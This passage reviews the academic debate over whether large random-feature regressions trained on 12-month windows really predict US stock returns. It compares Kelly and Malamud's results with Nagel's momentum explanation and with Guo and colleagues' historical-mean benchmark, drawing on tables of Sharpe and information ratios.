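The result depends on small models leaving out relevant features. *Virtue of Complexity* (양, 2025) reports that when the forecaster has every relevant feature, the Sharpe ratio tends to fall as the number of features grows relative to the number of observations.

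Kelly and colleagues tested the idea on the monthly return of a broad index of US shares from 1926 to 2020. They started with 15 predictors, 14 from Welch and Goyal's data plus the previous month's return. To make each feature, known as a random Fourier feature, they drew 15 random weights, took the weighted sum of the predictors and applied a sine or cosine function. They kept these weights fixed and estimated only the coefficients on the features. The largest model had 12,000 features and a rolling training window of 12 months, so γ was 1,000.

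The results resembled the theory. Volatility peaked when there were about as many features as months, and the average profit rose with the number of features. The largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and their alpha relative to holding the market had a t-statistic of 2.9. In later work, Kelly and Malamud's group found the same pattern in international shares, bonds, commodities and currencies.

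### Profits with a negative R²

The theory allows forecasts that make money and still have a terrible R². Kaniel (2022), in *Discussion*, highlights that the Sharpe ratio is positive everywhere even though the R² is sometimes massively negative. If an investor's position equals the forecast ŷ and the return is r, the monthly profit is ŷr. Song and Ding's identity for R² against a forecast of zero then becomes

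R² = [2 × average of ŷr − average of ŷ²] / average of r²

The first term is twice the average profit, and the second is a deduction for the size of the forecasts. Multiplying every forecast by ten makes the deduction a hundred times larger but leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, because the average profit and its standard deviation both grow tenfold.

In the running example, the OLS forecasts from 120 months have an R² of −14.4%. If the target were a return, trading on them would earn 0.02 a month on average with a standard deviation of 0.44, an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.16. Ridge has the same Sharpe ratio if it shrinks all coefficients by the same factor. The Clark–West statistic against a zero forecast is the t-statistic of this strategy's average profit, so a significant profit, like a significant Clark–West statistic, does not show that the forecasts are accurate.

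The size of the forecasts still matters to anyone who acts on them. The OLS forecasts in the example are about nine times too large, and an investor who took them literally would borrow far too much.

A strategy can also profit without timing the market. Shares have risen on average, so a strategy based on a constant positive forecast has the same Sharpe ratio as the market. Kelly and colleagues therefore report alpha relative to the market.

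### A weighted average of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy was profitable but disputes the reason. With more features than months, a ridgeless forecast from 12 months of data is

forecast = w₁rₜ + w₂rₜ₋₁ + … + w₁₂rₜ₋₁₁

The weights depend only on the predictors and roughly measure how closely each past month's predictors resemble today's. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months is close to exp(−2D), where D is the squared distance between their values of the 15 original predictors. The similarity is about 0.82 when D is 0.1, 0.37 when D is 0.5, and 0.02 when D is 2.

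With a century of training data, it would be sensible to forecast this way, by averaging the returns that followed months similar to the present. With 12 months of data and slow-moving predictors, the most similar months are the latest ones. When the predictors are volatile, even the latest months look different from the present, so the weights on all past returns shrink. The forecast is therefore high after the market has risen and largest in size when the predictors are calm, which traders would call a momentum strategy with volatility scaling.

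OLS and ridge forecasts are also weighted averages of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the predictors, so the formula alone is not a reason to reject large models. Nagel's argument depends on the short window, in which recency almost entirely determines the weights.

To test the explanation, Nagel wrote down a rule that uses no regression:

forecast = (0.05/average variance of the 15 predictors) × (12rₜ + 11rₜ₋₁ + … + 1rₜ₋₁₁)/78

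Inside the sum, the latest month gets 15% of the weight and the oldest month gets 1%. The table compares the information ratio of this rule with those of the 12,000-feature regression and of a version that calculates similarity directly from the 15 predictors. The information ratio is a strategy's yearly alpha relative to the market, divided by the volatility of the part of its return that the market does not explain. The t-statistics are in brackets.

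| Data | 12,000 features | Direct similarity | Momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.31 (2.9) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Predictors with randomised shocks | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.28 (2.6) | 0.39 (3.7) |

On the actual data, the momentum rule does at least as well as the regression. Once Nagel controls for the rule's returns, the regression's alpha falls by about two-thirds and its t-statistic drops to 0.9.

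(The regression's t-statistic of 2.4 is below the 2.8 in the original study for the same unpenalised regression, because Nagel does not divide returns by their past volatility, as Kelly and colleagues did. Even if the average return never changes, dividing it by a changing volatility gives a target that is partly predictable. Nagel puts the resulting R² at 0.43%, about three times Guo and Wachter's estimate for a typical published predictor.)

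For the second row, Nagel added an artificial component to returns that made rises tend to be followed by falls. A method that learned from the data should have stopped betting on momentum, but the regression kept giving positive weights to recent returns and lost money. The loss has a t-statistic of −1.8, which falls short of the usual threshold, and the artificial component had a standard deviation of about 10% a month, so no method could have learned much from 12 months of it. But a method that merely failed to learn should have earned an alpha of about zero, whereas one with a built-in bet on momentum would be expected to lose money.

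For the third row, Nagel kept the actual returns but randomly reversed the signs of the predictors' monthly shocks. This destroys most of the information the predictors could contain about returns but preserves their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods. The regression performed almost as well as before. This is the stronger of the two tests, although the timing of volatile periods might itself help to predict returns.

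### How much 12 months can teach

Nagel also calculates how well the method could do if the theory were exactly right. The calculation assumes that 12,000 uncorrelated features all matter equally, and that someone who knew their coefficients would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.38 a month. With twelve months of data, the coefficients can be estimated in only 12 of the 12,000 directions, which contain a thousandth of the signal on average. The attainable Sharpe ratio is 0.017 a year. If returns contained no noise, the ratio would still be only about 0.10, compared with the roughly 0.3 to 0.4 that the strategy achieved.

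Nagel's calculation is compatible with the theorem that more features help, because the theorem compares small and large models of the same complicated world, while the calculation shows how little anyone can learn about such a world in a year. On the same assumptions, a forecaster who used only 120 of the 12,000 features would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.002. Using all of them raises the ratio tenfold, but it remains negligible.

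The assumption of uncorrelated features is unfavourable to the method. Features built from 15 slow-moving predictors are strongly correlated, and if the signal lay in the few directions that vary most, 12 months of data could reveal more of it than if the features were uncorrelated. However, slow-moving predictors cover little of their usual range within a year, which reduces how much of the signal 12 months can reveal.

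The effect of window length also suggests that the regression was not learning a complicated relation. More data should help with such learning, yet the strategy did better with 12 months than with 60 or 120. By contrast, Antoine Didisheim and colleagues, including Kelly and Malamud, applied a similar method to thousands of individual shares and found a much higher Sharpe ratio with 360 months of training data than with 12. Nagel accepts that this looks more like real learning.

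### The missing intercept

Kelly and colleagues left the intercept out of their regression. The average monthly return is close to zero, but they divided returns by past volatility, and Guo and colleagues calculate that the scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Without an intercept, the regression can represent that average only through its features. Many features hardly change over 12 months, so they can substitute for the intercept.

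Guo and colleagues tested how much this mattered by subtracting each feature's average over the training window, which removes the substitute for the intercept, and still leaving the intercept out. Without a penalty, the Sharpe ratio for 1931–2020 fell from 0.40 to 0.18. With a penalty of 1,000, which had given the best results in the original study, it fell from 0.46 to 0.12. Little of the profit therefore came from changes in the features within the window.

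They then ran the regression with an intercept. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios for strategies that invest in proportion to each forecast. All the forecasts use 12-month windows.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 12-month mean | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen by validation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

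The regressions and the 12-month mean are almost interchangeable. Over the whole period, the unpenalised regression's alpha relative to the market has a t-statistic of 3.2, but this falls to 1.5 after controlling for the strategy based on the mean. Since 1975, neither regression has had a significant alpha even relative to the market alone. Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise find a correlation of 97.5% between the 12-month average return and the forecasts of a heavily penalised regression on random features.

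Without a penalty, the regression's out-of-sample R² is −0.02 for 1931–1974 and −0.01 for both 1975–2020 and the full period. These figures look close to zero because the benchmark, an average of 12 months of returns, is noisy. If returns were independent, its squared error would be about 8% larger than the true mean's, so an R² of −0.01 against it would correspond to about −0.09 against the true mean. The "historical average" in Guo and colleagues' explanation is also a simple momentum signal, so the explanation is closer to Nagel's than the name suggests.

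Guo and colleagues also used validation to choose the penalty in each window, from a range that ended at a billion. They selected the largest value in 48% of months and interpreted this as evidence that the features have no predictive value. That evidence is weakened by their validating each choice on a single month. As the penalty rises, the forecast moves from the ridgeless forecast to the 12-month mean. The actual return usually lies well outside the narrow range between these two forecasts, so the smallest or largest penalty usually gives the lowest error, each about half the time. A result near 48% could therefore occur even if a moderate penalty were best.

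Their randomisation test is more convincing. They replaced the features in each training window with a block of features from a randomly chosen period and left the returns unchanged. About two-thirds of the 100 randomised histories gave a higher Sharpe ratio than the real features.

The evidence is less clear-cut for the original specification, which has no intercept and leaves the features unchanged. Its alpha after controlling for the 12-month mean has a t-statistic of 1.9 with no penalty and 1.8 with a penalty of 1,000. Both are just below the usual significance threshold, so the original strategy may have contained something beyond the mean.

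### Four other criticisms

Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that the models had no intercept and that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 draws of the random weights, so no investor could have earned them. In 2025, Daniel Buncic included an intercept and averaged the forecasts over the draws before measuring performance, and the advantage of larger models disappeared. Nagel notes that averaging the forecasts first mainly improves the small models and hardly matters for the largest, since their forecasts barely differ between draws.

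Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi showed that errors in measuring the predictors can make the Sharpe ratio fall as a model grows. Hasan Fallahgoul used learning theory to derive limits on what any method could learn from such short samples, and concluded that these limits rule out learning a complex relation.

### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud argue in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025, revised November 2025) that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and emphasise implicit regularisation, the shrinkage that occurs without an explicit penalty. On this view, comparing 12,000 parameters with 12 months of data overstates the model's complexity, because the exact fit with the smallest coefficients is far more constrained than the parameter count suggests.

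Effective degrees of freedom do not measure this kind of regularisation. Nagel points out that a model that fits 12 months of data exactly always has 12 effective degrees of freedom. The count is therefore the same for a model with 14 features and one with 12,000, although the first is near the peak of the error curve and the second is far beyond it.

양 summarises the answers to individual critics in the July 2025 version of the reply:

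- To Buncic, Kelly and Malamud answer that they left out the intercept on purpose, to keep the model from simply picking up momentum. They add that averaging many small models produces what is in effect a large one, and that small models with high Sharpe ratios have much lower information ratios.
- To Cartea and colleagues, they answer that enough added noise will defeat any model, and that results from artificially noisy predictors conflict with those from real data.
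- To Nagel, they answer that a model will naturally miss a pattern if someone changes the returns but leaves the predictors as they were. They regard the momentum rule as a distillation of the large model, which nobody had proposed before seeing the model's results.

In their own placebo test, they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that were equally persistent but unrelated to returns, and the strategy stopped working. Nagel replies that these artificial predictors had constant volatility, which removes the volatility scaling that his explanation depends on. His test keeps the changes in volatility, and the strategy still works. The two tests suggest that the strategy depends heavily on the timing of volatile periods and little on the direction of the predictors' movements.

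The objection that the momentum rule was devised after the fact is fair if the question is whether an investor in 1950 would have thought of it. It is less relevant to whether the regression learned anything, because the rule reproduces most of the regression's alpha without any estimation. The objection also does not apply to the 12-month mean used by Guo and colleagues, which is one of the oldest benchmarks in the field.

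### What is still in dispute

Both sides accept that double descent occurs, that a very large model can forecast sensibly if its coefficients are shrunk, and that a small model may leave out useful predictors. Kelly recommends large models, particularly with shrinkage. Nagel expects that large, regularised models will often beat arbitrarily small ones, and says his results do not challenge this.

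Researchers disagree about whether a regression trained on 12 months of returns can learn when to hold shares. The evidence favours those who doubt it. A fixed rule performs as well as the regression, scrambling the predictors barely reduces the regression's performance, and nearly all the abnormal gains came before the 1970s. Results from bonds, currencies and foreign shares are inconclusive, because the same pattern would appear if simple momentum had worked in those markets too.

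A large set of candidate features may not require a large final model. In the pricing of individual shares, sparse models selected from a rich set of candidate factors have given investors higher risk-adjusted returns than dense models that keep all the factors. The extra candidates were useful there because they improved the selection of the few factors kept.

It will take a long time to learn from new data whether the timing strategy works. Kelly and colleagues' largest unpenalised model had an information ratio of about 0.3 a year. Even if that were the true ratio, the expected t-statistic would reach 1.645 only after 30 years of new returns.
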